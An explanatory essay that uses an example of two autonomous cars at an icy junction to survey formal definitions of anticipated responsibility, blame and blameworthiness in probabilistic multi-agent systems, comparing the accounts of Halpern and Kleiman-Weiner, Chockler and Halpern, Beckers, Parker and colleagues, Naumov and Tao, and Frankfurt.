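# How agents with probabilistic beliefs reason about their own responsibility when choosing strategies

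## What the problem is and how it is modelled

People mostly talk about responsibility after something has gone wrong. Researchers in multi-agent systems, the branch of computer science that studies several decision-makers acting in one environment, also treat it as something an agent can work out before acting. The agent, which may be a person, a robot or a program, can work out how responsible it would be for a bad result and take this into account when choosing what to do. To do this precisely, it needs a model of what everyone can do, an account of its own beliefs, and a definition of responsibility exact enough to compute.

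### Two cars on ice

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) introduces the problem with an example of two autonomous cars approaching a junction in snow. Car 1 is heading west and car 2 is heading north, and no light or sign controls the crossing. Each car either brakes or does not. A car that brakes may still slide on, with probability 0.2 for car 1 and 0.6 for car 2. The cars crash if neither stops.

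If both cars brake, they crash only if both slide. If the slides are independent, the probability of this is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, or about one in eight. If only car 1 brakes, car 2 is certain to enter the junction, so they crash if car 1 slides, which has probability 0.2. If only car 2 brakes, the probability of a crash is 0.6, and if neither brakes, it is 1.

Each car also receives a payoff for its choice: car 1 gets 3 for braking and 2 for not braking, and car 2 gets 1 for braking and 3 for not braking. A crash adds −3 for car 1 and −1 for car 2. It is a little odd that car 1 earns more by braking, since both cars are supposed to be in a hurry, but it is useful that one car has a reason to be cautious and the other a reason to go fast. A car's expected payoff is the payoff for its choice plus the crash payoff times the chance of a crash. When both brake, the chance of a crash is 0.12, so car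 1's expected payoff is 3 − 3 × 0.12 = 2.64.

| Car 1 | Car 2 | Chance of a crash | Expected payoff, car 1 | Expected payoff, car 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brakes | brakes | 0.12 | 2.64 | 0.88 |
| brakes | does not brake | 0.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| does not brake | brakes | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| does not brake | does not brake | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The figures in the table follow from the payoffs Mu and Najib state, but the general formulas they also give for these expectations do not.

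### The game behind the example

The junction is a small concurrent stochastic game. It is concurrent because the agents choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choices, and stochastic because the next state then depends on chance. Such a game has a set of agents, a set of states (with one marked as the start), the actions open to each agent in each state, and a transition function that takes a state and a joint action (one action per agent) and returns a probability for every possible next state. Labels record what is true in each state, and rewards assign numbers to states and actions.

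The game in this example has three states: the start, "crash" and "pass". From the start, the joint action in which both cars brake leads to "crash" with probability 0.12 and to "pass" with probability 0.88. The game never leaves either of those states once it reaches them. *Reasoning about Strategic Abilities in Stochastic Multi-agent Systems* (2024) calls nearly the same object a "probabilistic concurrent game structure" and also assumes that every agent can see the current state and the whole history of play, which matters a good deal for responsibility.

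A strategy is a rule that tells an agent what to do in each state, possibly by choosing at random with set probabilities. Only the start calls for a decision at the junction, so a strategy for car 1 comes down to one number, its probability x₁ of braking, and likewise x₂ for car 2. A strategy profile is one strategy for each agent, here the pair (x₁, x₂). Car 1 fails to stop with probability 1 − 0.8x₁ and car 2 with probability 1 − 0.4x₂, so the profile gives a crash probability of

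(1 − 0.8x₁)(1 − 0.4x₂).

If both cars toss a fair coin, that is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Mu and Najib restrict agents to memoryless strategies, which look only at the current state, whereas the 2024 definition lets a strategy depend on everything that has happened so far. The two kinds of strategy are equivalent when there is only a single decision. They can differ in longer games, because an agent with a deadline may want to act differently when one step remains than when five do, and a memoryless strategy cannot keep track of the number of steps.

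In this literature, an outcome is a statement about how events unfold, such as "a crash happens in the next step" or "a crash happens within two steps". Researchers write outcomes in a temporal logic, a formal language with operators for "next", "until" and "eventually", so that a program can test them against any course of events. Once a strategy profile is fixed, the course of events depends only on chance, so every outcome has a definite probability.

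A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile in which no agent gains by changing only its own strategy. The table contains exactly one. Car 1 does better by braking whatever car 2 does (2.64 against 0.2, or 2.4 against −1), and car 2 does better by not braking whatever car 1 does (2.8 against 0.88, or 2 against 0.4). So car 1 brakes, car 2 does not, and they crash with probability 0.2. Car 2 could reduce that to 0.12 by braking, but this would lower its own expected payoff by 1.92. Its payoff reflects the risk of a crash only through the one point it would lose itself, not the three points car 1 would lose. *Responsibility-aware Strategic Reasoning in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu, Najib and Oren, 2025) studies responsibility-aware agents, which weigh their expected reward against the responsibility they would bear, for instance by subtracting a penalty for it.

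### Chance in the world and belief in the agent

Both cars know the values 0.2 and 0.6, which describe the road and the cars. Car 1 may also be unsure of something already settled, such as what car 2 has decided to do.

Suppose car 1 does not brake. The chance of a crash is 0.6 if car 2 is braking and 1 if it is not. Car 1 cannot tell whether car 2 is braking and considers both cases equally likely, so it puts the chance of a crash at 0.8. A bystander who sees that car 2's brake lights are on puts it at 0.6. They agree on how the ice affects the chance of a crash, so their estimates differ only because the bystander knows that car 2 is braking.

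An agent can also be unsure of its current situation. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2023) uses the example of a junction without ice, where a car that moves always moves as intended. The first car knows that a second car is near but does not know whether it has already crossed. The icy road example can include the same uncertainty. Car 1 might be 90 per cent sure that car 2 has gone, and expect it not to brake if it is still there. Based on that belief, driving on carries a 0.1 risk of a crash, even though a crash is certain if car 2 is in fact still there and not braking.

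For responsibility, it matters which probabilities come from the world and which from the agent, because an agent can be at fault for what it believes. Modelling the belief as a random first move that decides whether car 2 has gone would give the same numbers but would not record this difference. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, describe a doctor whose treatment kills a patient. The doctor caused the death and may bear full responsibility for it, but should perhaps not be blamed if he or she did not know that the drug harms people with high blood pressure. They add that a court may care less about what the doctor knew than about what the doctor should have known. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, give the similar example of a driver who has had several beers and sincerely thinks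 an accident unlikely. They would not judge the driver by the driver's own probabilities, and their definition uses whatever distribution the person judging considers appropriate.

Limited knowledge also narrows what an agent can deliberately do. *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person facing a locked safe. The person knows that some password opens it and is able to type that password, but does not know which one it is. It would be harsh to hold this person responsible for the safe staying shut merely because they could have typed the right password.

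The formal models differ in how they treat chance and belief. Mu and Najib model chance but let every agent see the state. Parker and colleagues model a world without chance, in which an agent considers several starting situations possible but attaches no probabilities to them. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner represent belief most fully, as a probability distribution over causal models and background conditions. In their models everything follows with certainty once the background is fixed, so the ice becomes one more thing the agent is unsure about. Their worked cases concern single acts, not long interactions. Gladyshev and colleagues include both chance and limited knowledge, but their logic represents only which states an agent can tell apart, not how likely each one is.

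### Before and after the event

The word "responsible" has several meanings. It can name a virtue, as in a responsible child, or a role, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* points out. It can also refer to a duty, as when we say that a country has a moral responsibility to help another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* separates that use from accountability, which depends on a person's relation to what they have done. Parker and colleagues make the same distinction between forward-looking responsibility, an obligation to bring something about or prevent it, and backward-looking responsibility, which is accountability for something that occurred.

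The research focuses mainly on anticipated responsibility. An agent anticipates responsibility when it works out, before acting, that its plan could leave it accountable afterwards. It is predicting a backward-looking judgment. The term "forward-looking" is used in different ways. Gladyshev and colleagues apply it to cases where agents may become responsible by acting in a certain way, which is much closer to anticipation than to duty.

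Judgments made before and after the event can differ even when nobody has made a mistake. In the equilibrium, car 1 brakes and car 2 drives on. Beforehand, car 2 could lower the chance of a crash by 0.08, from 0.2 to 0.12, if it braked. If a crash then happens, car 1 must have slid, because it had braked. Given the slide, car 2 would have prevented the crash with probability 0.4 if it had braked. An investigator therefore judges that car 2's failure to brake mattered five times as much as it did when car 2 made its choice, because the investigator knows about the slide.

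Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect autonomous agents to rely mainly on prospective notions when deciding what to do. They call blameworthiness, as they define it, purely prospective because it depends on beliefs held before the act, and they call causality purely retrospective. People also seem to distinguish between the two perspectives. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner cite work by the psychologist Fiery Cushman, who found that judgments of how wrong an act is depend largely on the agent's state of mind, while judgments about punishment also depend on what happened.

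### Cause, blame and moral responsibility

Causal responsibility requires only that an agent's conduct contributed to the outcome, and it takes several forms. Parker and colleagues distinguish active responsibility, which is acting so that the outcome is bound to occur, from passive responsibility, which is letting it occur when one could have prevented it.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness measures, roughly, how much an agent believed it could have lowered the probability of an outcome by acting otherwise. The degree is lower if the alternative was costly. A high degree does not imply that the agent acted wrongly. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people think it reasonable to pull the lever, but under this definition whoever pulls it is fully blameworthy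 for the one death, because leaving the lever alone would have prevented it.

Intention is missing, though they count it along with causality and blameworthiness among the ingredients of moral responsibility. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have performed the act had the act made no difference to that outcome. Car 2 would still drive on if a crash were impossible, so it does not intend one, however much blame it may deserve for the danger.

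Others do not try to give a full account of moral responsibility. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions. They consider President Truman partly responsible and to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but write that deciding whether he acted reprehensibly would also require examining what else he could have done. Parker and colleagues hold that an agent is morally responsible for an outcome only if it knew that its actions would or might contribute to it, but that this knowledge is not sufficient. Mu and Najib hope their measure can help towards a moral account but do not offer it as one.

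### What the models leave out, and why designers want them

All of these definitions compare what an agent did with what it could have done. If determinism is true and rules out free will, nobody could have done otherwise and there is nothing to compare. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner mention the problem in a footnote and assume that agents always have choices. The modeller then decides what counts as a choice. Someone acting with a gun to his head has one available action or two, depending on whether the modeller lists sacrificing his life as an option.

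The example also leaves out legal liability. The junction has no right of way, no insurer and no manufacturer, and the table doesn't show who should pay for the damage. Mu and colleagues suggest that responsibility measures could help set rewards and penalties, particularly when combined with explicit norms, but they treat the study of norms as outside their scope.

Trust is one reason to build agents that reason this way. Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues (2022), in *Reasoning About Responsibility in Autonomous Systems*, argue that efforts to make autonomous systems trustworthy would benefit from technical ways of capturing the various forms of responsibility. Gladyshev and colleagues stress the need to find out which part of an AI system was responsible when it produces an unsafe outcome. Parker and colleagues make the most specific claim, that agents which try to minimise their anticipated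 responsibility for a bad outcome can often guarantee that it does not occur, even in some cases where they cannot communicate and no single agent could prevent it alone. They prove this for their model, but leave to future work the full implementation that would test it on real planning problems.

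## Blame measured from what an agent believes

### Responsibility before beliefs come in

Chockler and Halpern start with causation and add the agent's beliefs afterwards. They describe a situation by variables and structural equations, each of which gives the value of one variable in terms of others. The values that come from outside the model make up the context. In the junction example, the context determines whether each car brakes and whether it would slide if it did. Under the equations, a car fails to stop if it slides or does not brake, and the cars crash if neither stops. To find out what would have happened if car 2 had braked, we set its braking variable directly and solve the equations again.

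Chockler and Halpern use a definition of causation that Halpern had developed with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Under this definition, a vote is a cause of a candidate's victory if it would have been decisive had some of the other votes gone differently. Each vote in an 11 to 0 win is therefore a cause, even though the candidate would have won without it. A simpler definition, which counts an act as a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it, leads to the strange conclusion that none of the votes helped to cause the victory. Halpern and Pearl's definition has further conditions that exclude, for example, a rock that reaches a bottle just after another rock has shattered it.

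The degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of changes elsewhere that would make the act decisive. An act that is not a cause has degree 0. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 win, no other voter has to switch, so each of the six winning voters has degree 1.

The degrees are therefore not shares of a fixed total, and Chockler and Halpern admit that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. The only voter in a 1–0 election and each of the 100 voters for the winner in a 100–99 election get degree 1, though the latter may well feel less responsible. If one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch that can hold 999 and another dumps 100, they also get equal degrees, unless the modeller weights the variables.

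### Blame as expected responsibility

Nothing so far depends on what anyone believed, but the degree of blame does. For each situation that the agent considers possible before acting, one takes the degree of responsibility the act would have there, multiplies it by the probability the agent gives that situation, and adds up the results:

blame = Σ P(situation) × (degree of responsibility in that situation).

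The situations can differ in their facts, such as whether a patient has high blood pressure, and in how the world works, such as what a drug does to people who have it.

In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy is about to throw a rock at a bottle and considers four situations equally likely. If Billy has already broken the bottle, her responsibility would be 0. If their rocks hit at the same moment, it would be 1/2. If her rock arrives before his, or if he does not throw, it would be 1. Her degree of blame for the broken bottle is the average across the four situations, 5/8.

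An agent's degree of responsibility for an outcome can be 1 while its degree of blame is 0, and the reverse is also possible. Ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, knowing that exactly one rifle holds a live bullet but not which. The man with the live bullet has degree of responsibility 1 for the death, and the other nine have 0. If each marksman thinks all ten rifles are equally likely to hold the live bullet, each has degree of blame 1/10. If the man with the live bullet was instead certain that he was firing a blank, he still has degree of responsibility 1, but his degree of blame is 0. A marksman who fired a blank but was certain that he had the live bullet has degree of blame 1 and degree of responsibility 0.

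We can calculate the same sum from the beliefs people hold after the event. Chockler and Halpern give an example in which spraying a cornfield with insecticide raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20 to 30 per cent, and a cold costs the neighbour $300. Before anyone is ill, the spraying costs the neighbour $30 on average. Once the neighbour has a cold, there is a one in three chance that they would not have caught it without the spraying. The farmer's degree of blame is then 1/3, and the corresponding damage is $100.

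### The degree of blameworthiness

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner keep the probability distribution over causal models and contexts but no longer count changes. They compare what the agent did with each thing it could have done instead. For an act a and an alternative a′,

drop = max(0, P(outcome if a) − P(outcome if a′))

blameworthiness relative to a′ = drop × (N − extra cost)/N.

The extra cost is how much more a′ costs than a, or 0 if it costs no more. The degree of blameworthiness of a is the highest value that any alternative gives.

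Cost here means the burden of performing the act, such as effort, time, emotional strain or danger. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner include it because of cases like Bob's. Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. He did nothing, and Tom died. The drop is 1, the largest possible, but people do not usually blame someone in Bob's position.

The number N controls how much the cost affects blame. It must be larger than the highest cost of any action, which keeps the factor above 0. If giving up his life has a cost of 100 for Bob and doing nothing has a cost of 0, his degree of blameworthiness is about 0.01 with N = 101 and 0.9 with N = 1,000. As N grows further, the effect of the cost approaches zero.

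Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give no rule for choosing N. They call the size of the reduction somewhat subjective, expect N to depend on the situation, and leave it partly to the modeller which features of an act count as costs. In practice, whoever makes the judgment chooses N. This should not be the agent itself, because it could excuse almost any neglect by setting N just above the cost of the alternative. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) extend the definition to groups in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*. They add that the costs could be those society recognises or those a particular agent sees, and ask only that whoever applies the definition make clear which.

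Blameworthiness is measured separately for each outcome. Suppose that six people will die if nobody pulls a lever, and that pulling it would not save the first five but would cut the sixth person's chance of dying to 0.2. Someone who doesn't pull it has no blameworthiness for the five deaths and, if pulling it requires no sacrifice, 0.8 for the sixth. The outcome need not be bad. If Bob does nothing when he could have shot Tom, his degree of blameworthiness for Tom's being alive is 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define praiseworthiness separately for good outcomes, by comparison with a default action such as doing nothing.

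### Car 2 drives on

Suppose that car 2 does not brake, and that it believed car 1 would brake with probability q. Car 1 then fails to stop with probability 1 − 0.8q. That is also the chance of a crash if car 2 drives on. If car 2 brakes, it still slides with probability 0.6, so the chance of a crash is 0.6(1 − 0.8q). By driving on, car 2 gave up a drop of

0.4(1 − 0.8q).

Under Mu and Najib's payoffs, car 2 would have lost two points by braking. This excludes the point it would lose in a crash, because that loss comes from the outcome rather than the act. With N = 10, the factor is (10 − 2)/10 = 0.8.

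| Car 2's belief that car 1 brakes (q) | Drop | Blameworthiness, N = 2.5 | N = 10 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.392 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.048 | 0.192 | 0.235 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.016 | 0.064 | 0.078 |

In each column of the table, car 2 is five times as blameworthy if it expected car 1 to drive on as if it expected car 1 to brake. This seems right, since a car that expects no help from the other should take more care. Across each row, changing N makes as much difference as changing the belief.

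With only two actions, N just scales the result. With more, it can also change which alternative determines the result. Suppose car 2 was certain that car 1 would brake, and could have pulled over before the ice, which rules out a crash but costs 5 points more than driving on. Pulling over lowers the probability of a crash by 0.2, and braking lowers it by 0.08. With N = 10, pulling over yields 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and braking yields 0.064, so car 2's blameworthiness rises to 0.1. With N = 6, pulling over yields only about 0.03 and braking about 0.05, so car 2's blameworthiness is based on its failure to brake.

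Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame for car 2 would equal the drop. A crash needs both cars to fail to stop, so whenever car 2 causes a crash by driving on, it could have prevented the crash by stopping. The two measures differ when an outcome has more causes than it needs. A voter in the 11–0 election who was sure how the other ten would vote has a degree of blame of 1/6 for the result but a blameworthiness of 0, because a different vote would not have made the result any less likely.

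### Beliefs the agent ought to have had

If blame depends on belief, an agent can lower its blame by believing something convenient. For example, if car 2 assumes without evidence that car 1 always brakes, its blameworthiness falls to 0.064 when N = 10. If car 1 in fact brakes half the time, and car 2 could easily have found this out, a better-informed car 2 would have had a blameworthiness of 0.192 for the same act. Car 2 can even lower its blame to 0 by believing that its own brakes never work on ice, because braking then seems pointless and the drop is 0.

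The reply, as with the driver who had been drinking, is to judge the agent by the beliefs it ought to have had. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who was too lazy to read a drug's warnings, and judge him by the probabilities he would have had if he had read them. In Chockler and Halpern's case of the fatal drug, a lawyer might argue that the doctor should have measured the patient's blood pressure, which the doctor never did. The standard therefore covers what an agent ought to look into as well as what it ought to conclude.

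Measuring blame this way requires choosing which beliefs to use. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have used the agent's beliefs before the act, the beliefs it should have had then, and its beliefs afterwards, and they leave it to the lawyer to persuade the court which to use. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) similarly contrasts models of liability that require actual knowledge of the facts with negligence models that require an agent to avoid reasonably foreseeable consequences. Friedenberg and Halpern suggest using society's view of what a reasonable agent would believe. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner doubt that people would agree on what that is, and propose trying a set of probability distributions instead of one. For instance, if every value of q from 0.5 to 1 were a reasonable belief about car 1, car 2's blameworthiness would lie between 0.064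 and 0.192.

For machines, a designer or regulator could set the standard in advance. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) do this in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* for systems in which an AI passes difficult cases to a person. They tested a weak image classifier that diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays and referred cases it was unsure of to a stronger classifier, which stood in for a doctor. In 83 of the system's 158 errors, the weak classifier did not refer the case, but the stronger one would also have got it wrong. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin still hold the AI and the designers of the referral mechanism responsible for these errors, because they assume that such an AI should always consider the possible benefit of asking for help. That may be a sensible rule for a hospital, but it is an assumption, and responsibility for more than half of the errors depends on it.

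Philosophers debate a related question, when ignorance is an excuse. *Ignorance as an excuse, formally* (Kubyshkina, Pereira and Petrolo, 2025) builds a logic on the work of the philosopher Rik Peels, who imagines giving his daughter chocolate that a maniac has secretly poisoned. If he had no reason to suspect anything, he is blameless. If he had heard on the news that someone was poisoning chocolate in the neighbourhood, and noticed that the bar was open, he is partly to blame, though less than if he had known it was poisoned. In the logic, an agent is excusably ignorant of a fact if the fact is true but holds in none of the other scenarios the agent considers. An announcement can end the excuse by adding a scenario in which the fact holds.

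This agrees with the probabilistic measure at the extremes. An agent that assigns zero probability to every situation in which its act makes a difference has blameworthiness 0, and one that suspects a danger has some blameworthiness. The logic also has the same gap, because its condition for excusable ignorance concerns only which scenarios the agent considers, not why it left the others out. Kubyshkina and colleagues assume that the ignorance they model excuses the agent. Someone still has to decide whether a car that never considered ice in January should have considered it.

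### Outcomes that would have happened anyway

Requiring agents to hold reasonable beliefs does not stop them from escaping blame when the beliefs that excuse them are accurate. Friedenberg and Halpern describe 100 fishermen on a lake where the fish will die out if at least 10 of them overfish. Each expects at least 10 others to overfish, so each overfishes, and the fish die out. Every fisherman has a degree of blameworthiness close to 0, since his own restraint would almost certainly have changed nothing, and his beliefs were hardly unreasonable, since they turned out to be true. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore assess the group's blame first and then divide it among the members.

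Chockler and Halpern's measure does a little better here. If all 100 fishermen overfish, 90 others would have to stop before one man's catch became decisive, so a fisherman who was certain of the facts has a degree of blame of 1/91. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think this older notion could help allocate a group's blame to its members.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept a similar result for a single person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Jones poisons Smith. If he had not, a man called Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith instead. If Jones was certain that Black would try and succeed, his degree of blameworthiness for Smith's death is 0. They find this reasonable and compare Jones to someone who votes for a candidate whom the army will install whatever the result. The comparison is not very reassuring, because Jones, unlike the voter, killed someone. Halpern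 and Kleiman-Weiner add that nobody is likely to be so certain in practice, and that any doubt about Black gives Jones some blame.

They can still say that Jones intended the death. Under their full test, an agent intends the smallest set of effects such that, if those effects were going to happen anyway, some other act would have been at least as good for the agent. If Car 2 were going to save the time anyway, braking would be at least as good for it, so it intends to save time.

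Whether an agent intends a harm can depend on how the modeller divides events into variables. In the loop version of the trolley problem, the side track rejoins the main one, and the trolley stops before reaching the five people only because it hits the man on the side track. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person who pulls the lever intends to hit him but not to kill him. If one variable covers both, that person intends his death.

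Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner are unsure how to combine intention and blameworthiness, so they keep the two separate. If an agent chose its actions only by their degree of blameworthiness, and was certain that Black would ensure Smith's death anyway, it would find no reason not to poison Smith.

### Beckers's condition on beliefs

In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) deals with such cases by changing the condition on beliefs. On this account, an agent is responsible for an outcome only if its act caused the outcome and it believed it could have avoided responsibility by acting otherwise. That belief is difficult to define. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure suggests that the agent must have failed to minimise the probability of the outcome. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees had proposed that it must have failed to minimise the probability of causing the outcome.

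Beckers uses a bomb example to show that minimising the probability of an outcome can conflict with minimising the probability of causing it. Two assassins each control a switch, and the bomb explodes if either switch is on. The second assassin thinks it 60 per cent likely that the first will turn his on, so turning on his own switch raises the probability of an explosion from 0.6 to 1. But the bomb is wired so that if the first switch is on, leaving the second off helps to set off one of the detonators. The second assassin therefore has a 0.6 chance of causing the explosion if he leaves his switch off and only a 0.4 chance if he turns it on. He turns it on, the first assassin does not, and the bomb goes off. The second assassin did the right thing by Braham and van Hees's condition. Beckers takes it as obvious that the second assassin is responsible, and concludes that the probability of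 the outcome has to come first.

The probability of causing it still matters when the first comparison is a tie. Each member of a ten-man firing squad may be sure that the prisoner will die whether or not he shoots. No member's shot changes the probability of the death, so under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's condition nobody is responsible for it, which Beckers finds unacceptable. Beckers's own condition is that at least one of two things must be true of some alternative, judged by the agent's beliefs:

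- it would have made the outcome less likely;
- it would have left the outcome equally likely but would have been less likely to cause it.

Every member of the firing squad meets the second condition, because he could have held his fire. Jones also meets it, even if he is certain about Black. The condition makes no difference at the icy junction, because braking lowers the chance of a crash by at least 0.08 whatever car 2 believes about car 1.

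Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility, which adds the drop in the outcome's probability to a weighted drop in the probability of causing it. Suppose that a reliable assassin and one who almost never shoots both fire, and either bullet would have killed the victim. The reliable assassin is more responsible, because he expected the victim to live if he did not shoot, while the other expected the victim to die anyway. Beckers cites experiments by Lara Kirfel and David Lagnado in which people judged similar cases the same way, but reversed their judgment when the outcome required both agents to act. The outcome at the junction also requires both cars to act, so car 2 becomes more blameworthy the more it expects car 1 to drive on.

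The comparison with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner is inexact, because they remark that what they call blameworthiness may be closer to what others call responsibility, whereas Beckers treats blame as a further judgment that presupposes responsibility and also considers harm and cost. Beckers's degree of responsibility therefore has no counterpart to N. It also requires that the outcome has happened and that the agent caused it, so an agent deciding what to do can use only the part about beliefs. That part uses the agent's own probabilities. Beckers often discusses what it is reasonable for an assassin to expect, but the formal definition does not require the expectation to be reasonable, so a car that trusts the other driver without good reason is judged as leniently as before.

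All of these accounts work best for a single decision. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner write that nothing in their framework changes if the agent chooses a strategy instead of an act, but finding the best alternative then requires searching over every strategy. An agent with two actions in each of ten states has 1,024 deterministic strategies. Friedenberg and Halpern allow one action per agent and leave sequences of actions to future work. Mu and Najib regard causal models of this kind as suited mainly to reasoning about beliefs and intentions.

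## When a strategy makes an agent responsible, and what it must know

The measures of blame above depend on how likely an agent thought an outcome was. Other researchers leave out probabilities and define responsibility by what an agent's choices ensured and what the agent could have prevented, so an agent is either responsible or not, with no degrees. Most of this work assumes that nothing happens by chance, so we assume for now that the cars have perfect brakes. A car that brakes always stops, and the two cars crash only if both drive on.

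### Active, passive and contributive responsibility

Parker and colleagues define three forms of causal responsibility for agents that follow plans. A plan is a fixed list of actions, one for each step, so unlike a strategy, it cannot react to what happens. Each definition applies to a particular starting state and to the plans the agents actually followed.

- An agent is actively responsible for an outcome if its own plan guaranteed the outcome whatever plans the others followed, and some combination of plans would have avoided it.
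- An agent is passively responsible if the outcome happened and the agent could have avoided it by following a different plan while everyone else's plans stayed the same.
- An agent is contributively responsible if the outcome happened and the agent belongs to some group whose plans together guaranteed it, while the plans of the group's other members did not.

Nobody can be responsible in any of these senses for something inevitable, such as the sun rising. The table applies the definitions to the junction. In the last row, a third car also arrives, and any two cars that enter together collide.

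| What the cars do | Outcome | Actively responsible | Passively responsible | Contributively responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both drive on | crash | neither | both | both |
| Both brake | no crash | both | neither | both |
| Car 1 brakes, car 2 drives on | no crash | car 1 | car 1 | car 1 |
| Three cars all drive on | crash | none | none | all three |

When both cars drive on, neither guarantees a crash, because the other could still have braked. But either could have prevented the crash by braking, so both are passively responsible. When both brake, each guarantees that there is no crash, and neither could have caused one by driving on alone. When three cars all drive on, no single car guarantees the crash, and none could have prevented it, because the other two would have collided anyway.

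Active and passive responsibility each imply contributive responsibility. An actively responsible agent is sufficient on its own, so it counts as a group of one. For a passively responsible agent, the group can be everyone, since all the agents' plans together guarantee what happened and that agent would have avoided it by changing its plan.

### Needed members of sufficient groups

The three-car crash has the same structure as an example that Parker and colleagues use to motivate the contributive notion. Three men push a car off a cliff, which takes at least two of them. Each man can truthfully say that the car would have gone over without him, so if that were an excuse, it would excuse all three.

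Parker and colleagues take their solution from Braham and van Hees. It is a version of the NESS test used in law and philosophy, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". To apply it to the first man, we can pick the group made up of him and the second man. Their two pushes are enough to send the car over whatever the third man does, but the second man's push alone is not, so the first man is a necessary member of a sufficient group. If the test kept the third man's push in place, the first man would not count as necessary, because the other two pushes would be enough without his.

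Parker and colleagues prove that whenever an avoidable outcome happens, at least one agent is contributively responsible for it. The plans of all the agents together guarantee the outcome, but because it was avoidable, the empty group does not. So if we remove agents one at a time, at some point removing an agent leaves a group that no longer guarantees the outcome. That agent is contributively responsible. The same result does not hold for the other two notions. As the table shows, nobody is actively responsible for the two-car crash, and nobody is even passively responsible for the three-car one.

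The drawback of the NESS test is that it is easy to pass. Every voter in an 11–0 election passes, because each vote belongs to a group of six that was enough to win but would not have been enough without it. Every winning voter in a 6–5 election passes too. Passive responsibility separates the two cases, because each winning voter in the 6–5 election could have changed the result alone and nobody in the 11–0 election could.

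### Could the agent have done otherwise?

Passive responsibility rests on the principle of alternative possibilities, that nobody is morally responsible for an act they could not have avoided. Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games*, use this principle to define when a group is to blame for an outcome. The group is to blame if the outcome happened and its members had a combination of actions that would have prevented it, whatever everyone else did.

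One example is a 2018 shooting in California, in which a four-year-old boy accidentally killed his two-year-old cousin. Police arrested the girl's grandfather on two charges. The first was having a gun despite an earlier felony conviction. Having the gun guaranteed that he was breaking the law, which is close to active responsibility. The second was child endangerment. He did nothing to force the girl's death, but he could have prevented it by locking the gun away.

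This condition is stronger than passive responsibility, which requires only that the agent could have prevented the outcome given what the others actually did. Suppose three cars reach the junction, cars 1 and 2 drive on, and car 3 brakes. Car 1 is passively responsible for the crash, because if it had braked, car 2 would have crossed alone. But car 1 could not have ruled out a crash by itself, since cars 2 and 3 might both have driven on. Under Naumov and Tao's definition, neither car 1 nor car 2 is to blame on its own.

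The two of them are to blame as a pair, because if both had braked, only car 3 could have entered. By the same reasoning, cars 1 and 3 are also to blame as a pair, even though car 3 braked. The definition depends on what a group could have done, so if a group had a way to prevent the outcome, it doesn't matter which members failed to do their part. It follows, as one of Naumov and Tao's axioms states, that a group to blame for an outcome in one course of events is to blame for it in every course of events where it happens. They defend a similar feature of their later work by pointing out that a headline blaming millennials for the decline of American cheese does not imply that no millennial likes it. That is a fair point about English, but the owner of car 3 could still object to the car being included in a blamed group.

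On ice, braking does not guarantee that a car will avoid a crash, so nobody is to blame under the definition. Outcomes that agents can only make less likely need a different treatment.

### Frankfurt's objection

Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argued that the principle is false. He thought it owed much of its appeal to cases of coercion, in which the same circumstances leave a person no alternative and also make the person act. But circumstances can leave a person no alternative without being what makes the person act. Suppose that Jones decides to do something for his own reasons, that someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty if he does anything else, and that he goes ahead because of his original decision. The threat would have been enough to make him act, but he did not act because of it, and Frankfurt saw no reason to hold him less responsible.

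A defender of the principle can reply that Jones could still have defied the threat. Frankfurt therefore changed the example to the one that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner later adapted. In this version, Black can tell what Jones is about to decide, and will hypnotise him or manipulate his brain if he is about to decide against the act that Black wants. Jones decides on the act by himself, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black, because his lack of alternatives had no influence on what he did.

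*Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* sets out the main reply, known as the flicker of freedom. Black has to base his prediction on some earlier sign, such as a moment of hesitation. Jones could have shown a different sign, so he had a slight alternative. Frankfurt's supporters answer that this alternative is too slight to matter. In Frankfurt's illustration the sign is a twitch of the face, and it is hard to see how the ability to twitch could make someone responsible for a decision.

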